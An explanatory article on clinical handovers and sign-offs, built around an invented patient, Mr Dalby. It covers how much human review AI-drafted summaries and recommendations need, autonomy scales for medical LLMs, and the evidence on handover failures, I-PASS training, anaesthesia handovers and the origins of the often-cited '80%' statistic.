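# Human Involvement in Clinical Handovers and Sign-offs When AI Supports Decisions

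## Handovers, sign-offs and the human in the loop

A clinical handover (a "handoff" in American usage) is the transfer of information about a patient, and responsibility for their care, from one clinician or team to another. *Good practice guidance* from the CMPA, which defends Canadian doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, lists the usual occasions: the end of a shift, a night or weekend on call, a colleague's holiday, a move from intensive care to a ward, and a move to another hospital. Software is now used in many of these handovers. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text, can summarise records and draft the document that travels with the patient. Other systems monitor vital signs and raise warnings, or propose a diagnosis or treatment. Doctors' organisations, developers and health authorities disagree about which steps still need a person.

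### Two transfers and a signature

Britain's National Patient Safety Agency defined handover as the passing of "professional responsibility and accountability" for some or all of a patient's care to someone else, temporarily or permanently. The British Medical Association Junior Doctors Committee's *Safe handover* (2004) printed that wording, and the Royal College of Nursing's *Nursing handovers* still uses it. This definition does not mention information. Cohen and Hilligoss define handover as an exchange of information about a patient between health professionals that accompanies a transfer of control or responsibility. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* (Perez D'Empaire and Amaral, 2017) adopts their definition. Control is transferred when a patient arrives in intensive care from the operating theatre, and responsibility is transferred when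 the night team takes over patients who stay in the same beds.

Responsibility for a patient can be handed over without the information needed to care for her. The Junior Doctors Committee describes a weekend on which the Saturday day team is told to take blood from a Mrs Smith because her kidney function may be getting worse. The ward has two patients of that name, and blood is taken from the wrong one. The day team is too busy to look at the result. The night team, told only that someone should check it, finds it normal. Meanwhile, the right Mrs Smith's potassium keeps rising until she has a cardiac arrest. Somebody had taken charge of her at each change of shift, but the reason for the test had not been passed on. A doctor who knew the reason might have distrusted a normal result.

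A doctor who delegates a task must also check that the colleague understands what he or she is taking on, according to *Best practice* from the MDDUS, a British medical defence organisation. One way to check is receiver synthesis, in which the clinician taking over restates the case and the plan so that the clinician handing over can correct mistakes. It is the last step of I-PASS, a widely taught handover structure (illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and synthesis by the receiver). Few doctors do it unprompted. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, studied thirty Geneva physicians who each took over four patients on a simulated Friday evening. All thirty asked questions, but only one restated what she had heard, and she did so for only one patient.

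In a sign-off, an authorised clinician approves a document, order or decision and becomes answerable for it. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team* points out that on-call doctors also use "sign-off" and "sign-out" for the handover itself. Approval is the narrower meaning, and the one that matters once software writes the draft. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the person responsible for each entry in a hospital record to date, time and authenticate it, and requires much the same for orders. Handovers and sign-offs often coincide, but a night doctor can take over twenty patients without signing anything, and a consultant can sign a letter about a patient without handing over their care.

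### A patient who passes from team to team

Most handovers connect stages of a clinical project, a course of care that several teams share, such as an operation and the intensive-care stay and discharge that follow. In an invented example, a surgeon performs emergency surgery on Mr Dalby, 67, removing a perforated section of his bowel and joining the two ends.

Mr Dalby once had a life-threatening reaction to penicillin, and the allergy is in his record. During the operation, the anaesthetist takes blood for culture to find out whether bacteria have reached his bloodstream and which ones. The result will take a day or more, and by then other doctors will be looking after him. The surgeon is slightly worried about the join because one edge bled less briskly than she wanted. She judged it good enough to leave, so her operation note describes a routine procedure and doesn't mention her worry.

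| Moment | Information that moves | Responsibility that moves | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre to intensive care | The operation, the allergy, the culture sent; the worry, if the surgeon mentions it | Hour-by-hour care goes to the intensive-care team; the surgeon keeps the surgical questions | Surgeon signs the operation note; intensive-care doctor signs the admission orders |
| Change of shift that night | His present state, jobs still to do | Day doctor to night doctor | Usually none |
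| Culture result | Laboratory to whichever doctor it can reach | None; somebody has to take the result up | A doctor signs a new antibiotic order |
| Intensive care to ward | Transfer summary, and a conversation between the teams | Intensive-care team to ward team | Consultant agrees that he can leave; a doctor signs the summary |
| Discharge home | Letter and medicines list to his general practitioner | Hospital to general practitioner | A doctor signs the letter and the prescription |

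The allergy is the easiest of the three to hand over, because the record has a place for it and anyone can copy it. The culture is harder because someone has to follow it up, and that person keeps changing. The Junior Doctors Committee notes that laboratory staff with a critical result often struggle to reach the responsible doctor, who may not be the one who requested the test. *When teamwork is not enough* also lists pending results among the items whose loss delays treatment.

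There is no field for the worry, although British guidance encourages staff to pass such things on. The Junior Doctors Committee wants doctors to discuss anticipated problems and outstanding tasks aloud as well as write them down, and the RCN template has a line for "any concerns however small". If Mr Dalby's pulse quickens on the ward on the fourth day, a doctor who has heard about the join will probably think of a leak and order a scan, while one who has read only the operation note has less reason to.

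### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Decision support is software that gives clinicians summaries, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. For Mr Dalby, an LLM might draft the transfer summary, a warning system might flag his faster pulse, and a third program might suggest an antibiotic based on his culture result and allergy.

Until recently, handover technology was much simpler than this. *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies published between 2010 and the start of 2024. Fifteen covered simple checklists inside the electronic record, thirteen covered electronic versions of I-PASS and similar structures, and only five covered tools that are filled in automatically from the record. None reported a successful clinical use of AI for handover. The field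 has changed since that search closed. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) counted 36 registered trials of text-based clinical AI in 2018 and 252 in 2025.

Three arrangements between the software and the clinician need separate names. With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, a suggested antibiotic is not prescribed until a doctor signs. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene, as when a pump adjusts Mr Dalby's blood-pressure drug and a nurse watches the screen. An autonomous system acts on a defined task without a clinician reviewing each case. The line between on the loop and autonomous depends partly on staffing. If the nurse has six other patients and rarely looks at the pump, the arrangement is autonomous in practice.

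Some definitions of the human in the loop are stricter. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) uses the term only for control that a person exercises while the system is working, through confirmation gates, pauses when the system is uncertain, and the ability to undo a step, so approving the finished product does not qualify. That makes sense for software that takes ten steps to produce one order, since a doctor who sees only the order cannot tell that step three used the wrong allergy entry.

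The World Medical Association (WMA), which represents national doctors' associations, calls its version of the human in the loop "physician-in-the-loop". The statement it adopted in Porto (WMA, 2025) requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they shape care. The same statement allows AI to perform specific, well-defined tasks independently under human accountability. These two provisions are hard to reconcile, because a pump that changes a dose every few minutes is shaping care without a physician reviewing each change.

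Most of the experience with autonomy comes from such pumps. Of the 8,532 AI trials that Rokach found in the American registry, 184 tested systems that could change treatment without mandatory human review of each decision. Glucose control in diabetes accounted for 125 of them and anaesthesia or sedation for another ten; others dealt with oxygen, ventilation, blood pressure or nerve stimulation. These counts are rough because Rokach used an LLM to sort the registry entries, and a registered trial is not a device in use. Even so, most of these systems adjust treatment to bring a continuously measured signal, such as glucose, towards a target, and a handover has no equivalent signal.

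### What a supervised agent may do

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed scale for LLMs, sorting systems from L0 to L3 by what they may do rather than how well they do it.

An L0 system provides explanations. It can tell Mr Dalby's daughter what a blood culture is, but it gives no advice about her father. An L1 system extracts and rearranges what the record already contains, for example to draft a transfer summary. An L2 system makes recommendations, such as which antibiotic to use given the patient's organism and allergy. It still cannot write to the record, so a doctor has to read the advice and turn it into an order, which Ye and colleagues regard as added work and a chance for transcription errors.

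L3 is the supervised agent, an LLM that can plan a series of steps and operate other software. When the culture grows something, an L3 agent may fetch the result, look up the allergy, draft the change of antibiotic, write a message to the pharmacist and queue both drafts. A clinician must then review the order independently, and may alter it, before anything happens. Ye and colleagues expect later systems to carry out some low-risk steps under a standing approval, without a signature for each.

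Each level of this scale inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it. If the L1 step misses the penicillin allergy, the L3 agent can produce a complete order for a penicillin, and the doctor who reviews it will see nothing odd unless she remembers the allergy or checks the record. Saying that a system "only writes the summary" therefore understates the risk. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) made a similar point about software that writes patients' histories straight into permanent records with no human oversight, warning that across enough patients, the mistakes would severely affect lives.

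The scale stops at supervision. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) adds a further level, at which an agent would run a whole clinical workflow and call a human only for exceptions, but acknowledges that no current system fully reaches it. Automatic insulin delivery doesn't reach it because it controls one variable rather than a workflow. The interviews in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* likewise indicate that what companies market as agents provides only closely bounded assistance on the wards. The limits on autonomy are shifting, though. Utah has a pilot of autonomous prescribing, as Henry (2026) mentions in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

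### Four questions instead of one

The question of whether clinical AI needs a human in the loop groups together acts that have little in common, and Mr Dalby's case includes at least four of them.

A handover drafted by AI may leave out clinically important information (omission) or include a statement that the patient's record does not support (fabrication). Whether AI should be allowed to write handovers depends largely on whether the doctor who signs them would notice these errors.

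An AI summary cannot fully replace the handover conversation. Even a flawless summary of Mr Dalby's record would leave out the surgeon's worry, because the record does not contain it. A file in an inbox also does not show that anyone has accepted responsibility for the patient.

Software can monitor a pulse all night, which no nurse with a full bay of patients can do. But a warning helps Mr Dalby only if it leads to escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with the authority or skill to act on it. A false warning takes attention away from other patients who need it.

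The last question is whether AI may make the decision itself. This is the only question that involves removing human approval altogether, and the answer may well differ between controlling a drug infusion with a measurable target and deciding whether to reopen an abdomen.

The argument for human involvement is that people catch errors, know things that nobody wrote down, and can be held responsible. There is some evidence that having a different doctor review a patient helps. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral cite an intensive-care study in which patients had more tests and more changes of treatment, and fewer died, when the night doctor had not treated them during the day. Amaral led that study, which covered a single centre, and other differences between the nights might explain the association. On responsibility, the WMA holds that final accountability for diagnosis and therapy must always lie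 with the physician, and the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policy in 2026 that AI should assist and should not decide autonomously.

Human review is a limited safeguard because reviewers miss errors, tire, and approve by habit. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it failed to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. Ye and colleagues describe some clinicians who accept too many suggestions and others who ignore alerts because they are tired of seeing so many. They blame busy workflows and long sessions, which more accurate software would not fix. A ward doctor who has signed forty sound drafts this month will probably read the forty-first faster. If that draft omits a patient's allergy and she signs it without noticing, her signature still establishes who is answerable for the summary, and the next team may reasonably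 assume that someone checked it.

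## How handovers fail and how much harm follows

For a handover to help a patient, someone must find out the relevant fact and pass it on. The clinician taking over must then hear it correctly, understand why it matters and act on it. Handovers fail at each of these points, and also when nobody is sure whose job the next step is.

### Between the bedside and the next shift

Some information goes missing because the person handing over never had it. For *Completeness of the operating room to intensive care unit handover*, observers watched 97 patients arrive in intensive care from theatre. Junior doctors gave most of the handovers, and no surgeon attended. Handovers lasted two minutes and 26 seconds on average, and the shortest took 15 seconds. About a third were interrupted, usually by the handling of the patient or a phone call. In that hospital, the intensive-care team would have heard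 about the worrying join in Mr Dalby's bowel only if his surgeon had mentioned it to the anaesthetist first.

More often, the clinician knows the fact and leaves it out. Reime, Tangvik and colleagues (2024), in *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication*, scored 25 handovers from intensive-care nurses to ward nurses at a Norwegian hospital before a short training programme and 25 after it. Almost every handover covered the patient's condition and treatment, but only one in each group mentioned an allergy. The score sheet listed allergies "if relevant", and some of these patients presumably had none, so the rate of omission is unknown. Nurses mentioned limits on treatment, such as a decision not to resuscitate, in none of the first 25 handovers and three of the second 25. A trainee quoted in *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives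 across an institution* said that leaving out a patient's resuscitation status caused confusion when the patient became unstable overnight.

Staff who know their patients well seem to leave out background information at handover. Yari, Izadi-Avanji and Sabery (2026), in *Assessment of clinical handover among ICU nurses*, observed 370 shift handovers in six Iranian intensive-care units. The nurses reported laboratory tests and consultations, when relevant, more than 95% of the time, but gave the reason for admission in only 21% of handovers and the past medical history in 19%. Yari and colleagues suggest that nurses who had looked after the same patients for several shifts assumed everyone already knew this information. Dialysis nurses gave the same explanation in *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*. One described a technician who started the second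 shift without being told that a patient was to have no heparin, a drug that prevents clotting.

Handovers can also fail to pass on pending results, like Mr Dalby's blood culture. In *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, Omer, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at a Sudanese teaching hospital about handovers from the emergency department to internal medicine. Only two of the 13 who replied reported that pending tests and treatments were passed on. A week after I-PASS training, all 13 did. These figures are only weak evidence, because so few doctors replied and no one observed the handovers.

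Handovers often lack a contingency plan, even where doctors have had training. The Geneva physicians whom Huber and colleagues studied passed on 52% of the items that three senior doctors considered essential, and supervisors did no better than residents. More than half of their handovers contained no contingency plan, although the senior doctors' own versions also had none for three of the eight cases. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, Marquez, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) observed 38 handovers at a Californian children's hospital that trains all its residents in I-PASS every year. Half of the handovers had some failure, and the most common was a missing contingency plan, which occurred in 12. The breakdown is rough, because the categories add up to 38 failures in 19 handovers, although only a tenth of handovers reportedly had more than one kind of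 failure.

Marquez and colleagues also recorded incorrect information in ten of the 38 handovers. An observer may not be able to tell whether the speaker got the fact wrong or the listener misheard it. Either way, neither has a reason to check it. In the case of the Mrs Smith whose potassium kept rising, for example, each team thought it knew which patient needed the blood test.

Information can also be passed on intact but not acted on. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) includes an account from a doctor in Atlanta who wrote recommendations in the new handover tool, which the night staff had to open separately. The doctor found that nobody carried out the recommendations if the night staff weren't committed to the system.

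Handovers sometimes pass on information but leave responsibility unclear. Arora, in *Informational Packet on Handoff Work*, describes handovers in Chicago in which information and responsibility were transferred at different times and places. Osman, Hamed and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, audited a Sudanese hospital where every handover included a to-do list, but not all gave a time and an owner for the tasks. The proportion that did was 78% at first, fell to 42% after the first round of training, and reached 100% in the final audit. Doctors on call may also not regard the patients as theirs. Marquez and colleagues cite a study in which 40% of residents did not expect to make many decisions about the patients they were covering.

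### What senders think they have conveyed

An observer with a checklist can record what the speaker said, but not what the listener understood. *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) measured the difference between the two at a children's hospital in Chicago where conditions for handover were good. The interns met at a fixed time in a dedicated room, senior residents supervised, and the outgoing intern also supplied a written document.

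Immediately after the handover, a researcher asked the outgoing intern to predict which points about each patient the incoming intern would list as most important, and why. About an hour later, the incoming intern gave the actual list. Both had the written handover in front of them. This produced 19 matched pairs of interviews about 72 patients.

For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern's first item was not the one the outgoing intern expected. For 40%, the incoming intern did not mention the expected item at all. Later papers sometimes confuse the two figures. Huber and colleagues, for example, cite the study as showing that the most important element is "not transmitted" in 60% of cases. On average, outgoing interns expected their colleagues to name 2.6 important items per patient, but the colleagues named 1.6. When the outgoing intern had a reason for an item, the incoming intern failed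 to give that reason 60% of the time.

An outgoing intern expected a colleague to mention three things about a child: to follow the surgeons' recommendations, to restart feeds after the operation and stop intravenous fluids if that went well, and to switch to oral antibiotics the next day. The colleague mentioned only the feeds and a possible call from another hospital, on which the colleague would defer to the child's own doctor.

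Incoming interns named 65% of the tasks and 69% of the "if this happens, do that" instructions, but only 38% of the items that were simply things to know. If the same holds for Mr Dalby, "chase the blood culture" is much more likely to get through than "one edge of the join bled less than I wanted". The surgeon could make her worry more likely to get through by turning it into an instruction, such as "if his pulse rises, think of a leak and call me".

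The incoming interns still rated how well the handover had prepared them at 8.8 out of 10, higher than the 8.0 that outgoing interns had predicted. This is a reason to distrust audits that ask staff how confident they feel. Interns late in the year communicated no better than new ones.

Chang and colleagues explain the results with psychological research on conversation. Speakers overestimate how clear they are because they already know what they mean, especially when they share a lot of knowledge with the listener. Arora concludes that clinicians are most likely to miscommunicate with the colleagues they know best. That would fit the intensive-care nurses who skipped the patient's history.

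Besides its size, the study has the important weakness that its interviews cannot distinguish miscommunication from a difference of clinical opinion. An incoming intern who left an item off the list may have heard it but thought something else mattered more. Receiver synthesis would have revealed either one.

### What I-PASS asks for, and the training around it

I-PASS gives a fixed place to the items that clinicians tend to forget. Illness severity comes first, so that the doctor taking over knows which patients to worry about. Hospitals often use the term "watcher" for a patient who is stable but may deteriorate. The patient summary covers the events leading to admission, the course in hospital, the current assessment and the plan. The action list gives each outstanding task a time and an owner. Situation awareness and contingency planning means saying what might go wrong and what to do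 about it. The conversation ends with receiver synthesis.

On Mr Dalby's first night in intensive care, the day doctor might introduce him as a watcher and summarise the operation and his penicillin allergy. She would ask the night doctor to ring the laboratory about the culture in the morning, and to call the surgeons if his pulse rose or he developed a fever. The night doctor would then repeat this in his own words. The worry about the join belongs under contingency planning, but she could include it only if someone had passed it on in theatre.

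Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested the I-PASS mnemonic as part of a much larger programme. Residents attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handover technique, practised in a one-hour role-play session and completed a computer module. Senior doctors were also trained, then watched residents hand over and gave them feedback using a standard form. Each hospital built the I-PASS headings into its written handover document and ran a campaign with a logo and posters. Every patient was supposed to have both a written and a spoken handover.

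### Nine hospitals, before and after

The study took place between 2011 and 2013 on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital spent six months measuring errors, six months introducing the programme and six months measuring again, at the same time of year as the first period. The hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event is less likely to explain the results. A research nurse at each hospital searched the records five days a week and collected reports from nurses and residents. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme.

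The two periods together covered 10,740 admissions:

| Outcome, per 100 admissions | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Near misses and harmless errors | 19.7 | 15.5 | 21% lower |
| Adverse events that no error caused | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |

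Preventable adverse events fell by about one for every 70 admissions. Spoken handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4), and residents spent no less time with patients and their families.

These are good results for a training programme, but the study design leaves some doubt about them. There were no comparison hospitals without the programme, so an unrelated improvement in care could have contributed. The research nurses knew which period they were in and might have searched less thoroughly in the second. Starmer and colleagues point out that adverse events unrelated to errors stayed level. This is somewhat reassuring, because a less thorough search should have found fewer of those too. The two doctors' classifications agreed only about 70% of the time before discussion.

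The change in errors also varied widely between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. At one of the other three, they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, an increase that could be due to chance. The two hospitals with the highest initial error rates, both above 50 per 100 admissions, had the largest absolute falls. Without them, the overall reduction calculated from the site totals is about 13%. Unusually high rates often fall when measured again, even without an intervention, so this effect may explain part of the 23% reduction. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, including the three where errors did not fall, so better handovers do not always lead to fewer errors.

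A larger follow-up, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), found results in the same direction across 32 hospitals, most of them training residents in internal medicine or paediatrics. Adverse events that residents attributed to handovers fell by 47%, and the proportion of spoken handovers with all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. This extends the findings beyond children's wards. However, the measure of harm is weaker because it relied on reports from residents who had just been through the training, and again there was no comparison group.

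Neither study shows which component worked. In the 2014 study, hospitals introduced the mnemonic, workshops, new document and supervision together, and the researchers compared the same hospitals before and after. Senior doctors' feedback could have caused the whole fall in errors, or the components might have worked only in combination. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to give different components to different hospitals, preferably at random. This matters for software because an electronic template is the easiest part of I-PASS to automate, and nobody knows how much of the benefit came from it.

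Hospitals that have tried parts of the programme have had mixed results. The Atlanta doctors in the study by Kapuria and colleagues had only the programme's mnemonic and a tool in the electronic record. They filled in the tool 45% of the time and stopped when the pilot ended, although most of those surveyed were satisfied with handovers. They complained that the tool required an entry for every patient, including stable ones, and that a chat message attached to the record was quicker. At the Norwegian hospital, half-hour teaching sessions, pocket cards and posters made handovers more orderly but did not significantly increase how much information the nurses included. That hospital used a different structure, ISBAR (identification, situation, background, assessment and recommendation), and was relocating at the time, so its results are only loosely comparable with those from I-PASS.

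Receiver synthesis, in which the doctor taking over summarises the case, seems particularly hard to establish. At the Sudanese hospital that Osman and colleagues audited, it happened in 38% of handovers at the start and only 3% after the first training, even though outgoing doctors' summaries had improved greatly. After more role play and reinforcement, it rose to 88%. Osman and colleagues think junior doctors in a hierarchical hospital hesitate to question or repeat what a senior has told them. They did not measure whether patients did better.

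### When the anaesthetist changes during an operation

I-PASS studies compare ordinary handovers with better ones, while researchers in anaesthesia have asked whether patients would be safer without the handover. In a complete handover, the first anaesthetist leaves during the operation and a second takes over until the end.

*Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes Among Patients Undergoing Major Surgery* (Jones, Cherry and colleagues, 2018) used the health records of about 313,000 adults in Ontario. Just under 6,000 of them had a complete handover of anesthesia care. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the groups reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points. If handovers caused that gap, they harmed about one in 15 of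 the patients who had one.

The randomised HandiCAP trial found no such harm. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality, Readmission, or Postoperative Complications Among Adults*, assigned about 1,800 patients at 12 German centres either to have a complete handover or to keep the same anaesthetist throughout. All had serious existing illness and were having operations expected to last at least two hours. In the handover group, 30% died, were readmitted or had a serious complication, compared with 33% of the other group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more, which makes an effect as large as the one in Ontario unlikely.

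The most likely explanation is that patients who have a handover in everyday practice are not a random selection. An anaesthetist whose shift ends at five hands over any operation still going on, and some of these have overrun because the surgeon had difficulties. Those patients would do worse even if the first anaesthetist stayed. Researchers can adjust for age, existing illness and type of operation, but routine records are poor at describing what went wrong before the handover. In Ontario, adjustment cut the gap from 15 points to 6.8, so the two groups were clearly very different to begin with, and better records might have cut it further. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who has a handover.

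The Ontario figure may include some harm from bad handovers that the trial did not reproduce. Staff who know that researchers are studying their handovers may take more care over them, and a planned handover between two prepared anaesthetists is safer than a rushed one late in the evening. Still, the randomised result deserves more weight on whether a handover in itself injures patients.

Neither result transfers easily to the wards. An incoming anaesthetist takes over one patient, with the monitors running and the surgeon present, whereas a night doctor may take over dozens of patients and see only a few of them before morning. HandiCAP suggests that changing doctors need not be harmful when conditions are good, but it is not evidence that ward handovers are safe.

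### What malpractice claims can and cannot tell

Malpractice claims include rare cases that may not occur in a trial of a few thousand patients. CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, analysed more than 23,000 American claims in *Malpractice Risks in Communication Failures* (2015). It found a communication failure in 30% of them, including 1,744 cases in which the patient died.

That count included failures between staff and patients as well as failures between clinicians. Humphrey, Sundberg and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims*, counted handover failures separately. They read 498 closed claims and found a communication failure in 49%. Of those failures, 40% involved a handover, so handovers featured in about a fifth of all the claims. The information most often miscommunicated included the diagnosis, the severity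 of the illness and the contingency plan. Claims with communication failures also cost more on average. Humphrey and colleagues judged that a handover tool could have prevented 77% of the handover failures, but they already knew how each case had ended when they made that judgement.

These analyses show that a failed handover can kill or disable a patient. They cannot show how often that happens, because nobody knows how many handovers took place in the same hospitals over the same years. Claims are also an unrepresentative sample, because most injured patients never sue, and those who do tend to have severe injuries and a case that a lawyer thinks can succeed. If a nurse notices that a drug chart omits an allergy and stops the injection, the handover has failed just as badly, but no claim follows.

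### Where the "80%" comes from

Papers about handover often open with a startling statistic, usually attributed to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The numbers are similar across papers, but they are percentages of different things. Several refer to sentinel events, the Joint Commission's term for unexpected events that cause death or serious harm.

| Paper | Figure | Percentage of what | Stated cause |
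|---|---|---|---|
| Reime and colleagues | 80% | Adverse events | Miscommunication during handovers |
| Huber and colleagues, abstract | Up to 80% | Preventable medical errors | Miscommunication |
| Huber and colleagues, introduction | 80% | Serious medical errors | Ineffective handovers |
| Yari and colleagues | 80% | Errors during the handover process | Poor communication |
| Yari and colleagues | 70% | Serious adverse events in hospitals | Insufficient or absent handovers |
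| Yari and colleagues | 65% | "Irreversible incidents" | Poor transfer of information at handover |
| Marquez and colleagues | 67% | Communication errors | Ineffective handovers |
| Starmer and colleagues | Two in three | Sentinel events | Communication failures, including those at handover |

These statements mean different things. Even if 67% of communication errors happen at handover, handovers could account for a small share of all harm. The claim that poor communication explains 80% of the errors made during handovers does not cover errors made at other times.

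The 80% figure goes back to material that the Joint Commission published in the early 2010s to promote its work on handovers. Its newsletter, *Joint Commission Perspectives*, stated in 2012 that an estimated 80% of serious medical errors involve miscommunication between caregivers during the transfer of patients, but it didn't describe a count of errors behind the estimate. "Involve" is also weaker than "cause", because miscommunication may be only one of several factors in an error. For example, a surgeon may operate on the wrong side after a muddled handover, an unmarked site and a skipped checklist.

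The figures between 65% and 70% probably come instead from the Joint Commission's tables of the root causes of sentinel events. Over the years, these tables listed communication as a cause of roughly two thirds of the events. One event could have several causes, and "communication" covered far more than handovers, including conversations with patients and families. Hospitals reported most of the events voluntarily. The Joint Commission warned that the reported events were a small proportion of the true number, and that readers should not use the tables to work out how often any cause occurs. At most, the tables show that when hospitals investigated such an event and chose to report it, they usually found that communication had been part of the problem.

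The nine-hospital study provides a rough check on the claim that handovers are behind 80% of what goes wrong in hospital. If that were true, such a large improvement in handovers should probably have reduced medication errors, the most common kind, by more than it did. Medication errors made up nearly half of those Starmer and colleagues recorded before the programme, and their rate fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, a change that could be chance. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third. The study cannot disprove the 80% figure, because the programme did not make handovers perfect and most of the errors it counted were minor.

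## What a handover conversation does that a document does not

A good transfer summary can give the next team most of the facts about Mr Dalby, but the doctor who wrote it does not find out whether anyone has understood it, and the reader has nobody to ask about what it leaves out. When clinicians talk, they can check understanding and ask questions, although many handovers include so little discussion that they offer little advantage over a document.

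### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Mr Dalby's surgeon comes with him to intensive care. From the operation and a long medical record, she first selects what to pass on, which is the perforation, the section of bowel she removed, the penicillin allergy and the blood culture. *Clinical Handover as Craft, Not Checklist*, which draws on two years of fieldwork with emergency-department staff, describes how clinicians shape the patient's story around the recipient and the next decision. An experienced consultant might need only a hint that the join was not perfect, whereas a doctor in his first month would need to be told the signs of a leak.

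The intensive-care doctor then asks the surgeon how happy she was with the join, and she tells him about the edge that bled poorly. He asks what would make her want to look again, and she names a rising pulse, a fever or worsening pain. None of this is in her operation note, and if he had only asked whether there was anything else, she would probably have said no.

They now both understand that the patient is stable but has one weak point. In a step called receiver synthesis, the doctor restates what he has understood: no penicillin, chase the culture tomorrow, and if the pulse rises, think of a leak and ring the surgeons. If he thought he should ring only for a positive culture, the surgeon would hear the mistake at once. Finally, he says that he will take over Mr Dalby's hour-by-hour care, and she confirms that her team will deal with any problem in the bowel.

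### How speakers know that someone has understood them

The standard account of this process comes from psychology. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share. A statement becomes part of the common ground only when one person presents it and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Clark and Brennan call this grounding.

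A listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may not catch the words, or may catch every word and still misunderstand. If the surgeon says "keep an eye on his pulse", the doctor might hear her perfectly and wrongly assume that she is worried about Mr Dalby's heart.

Speakers therefore look for evidence that they have been understood. A nod or an "uh-huh" is common but weak evidence, and a reply that makes sense as the next thing to say is stronger. When the exact words matter, people often repeat them. Clinicians call this read-back, and it suits a drug dose or a telephone number. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number more than 70% of the time. In another conversation that Clark and Brennan reproduce, a speaker gives an address as number forty-nine, the listener repeats "forty-one", and the speaker corrects it.

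Read-back would not expose the misunderstanding about Mr Dalby's pulse, because the doctor could repeat the surgeon's sentence exactly while still thinking about the heart. He would reveal the mistake if he restated the plan in his own words and explained the reason for it. This is the main argument for receiver synthesis over repetition. Clark and Brennan did not study hospitals, so the argument is an inference from everyday conversation.

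Clinicians often accept much weaker evidence that a colleague has understood. In *Critcomms*, a survey of Scottish ambulance clinicians who hand patients over to specialist teams, only 41% said they often or always received an immediate acknowledgement. About half (51%) reported some read-back, but the usual response was "thank you" (81%), which does not show that the colleague has taken in the information.

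How much people check each other's understanding depends on what they think is at stake. According to Clark and Brennan, they stop when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Speaker and listener may set different standards, as when a father teaching his young son a game keeps checking long after the boy is satisfied. The Chicago interns who felt well prepared, yet missed what their colleagues thought most important, had presumably stopped checking too early.

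Clark and Brennan also list what different media allow. Two people talking face to face share a place, see and hear each other, receive words as they are spoken, can react while the other is speaking, and take turns in order. A letter or an email has none of these properties, but the writer can revise it before sending it and the reader can go back to it later. Conversation and documents have different strengths, which is a good reason to use both. A doctor can look up the patient's allergy in a document at four in the morning, but has to ask the surgeon about the join before she leaves.

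### What the listener adds

Cohen, Hilligoss and Amaral (2012), in *A handoff is not a telegram*, object to treating handover as one-way data transmission. They accept that facts must arrive intact, but argue that the two clinicians build an understanding of the patient together, and that this understanding determines how the new clinician interprets what happens next.

One example is a 63-year-old man recovering from septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. His blood pressure dropped again overnight. The outgoing doctor thinks the treatment removed too much fluid, but can't rule out that the infection has returned. She could say that, and add that another drop should prompt antibiotics and a scan. Or she could say that he was "just a bit dry overnight". A doctor who hears only that has little reason to suspect infection if the pressure falls again.

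Cohen and colleagues explain such differences by mental models, the simplified pictures people form of what is wrong and what will probably happen. Two doctors with similar models can hand over quickly, but if the diagnosis is uncertain, they may agree on the same mistake. A doctor with a different model takes longer to brief but may think of something the first missed. This often comes out in questions. An incoming doctor who asks for a patient's oxygen level may not have heard the number, or may be wondering why a patient that ill is not on a ventilator.

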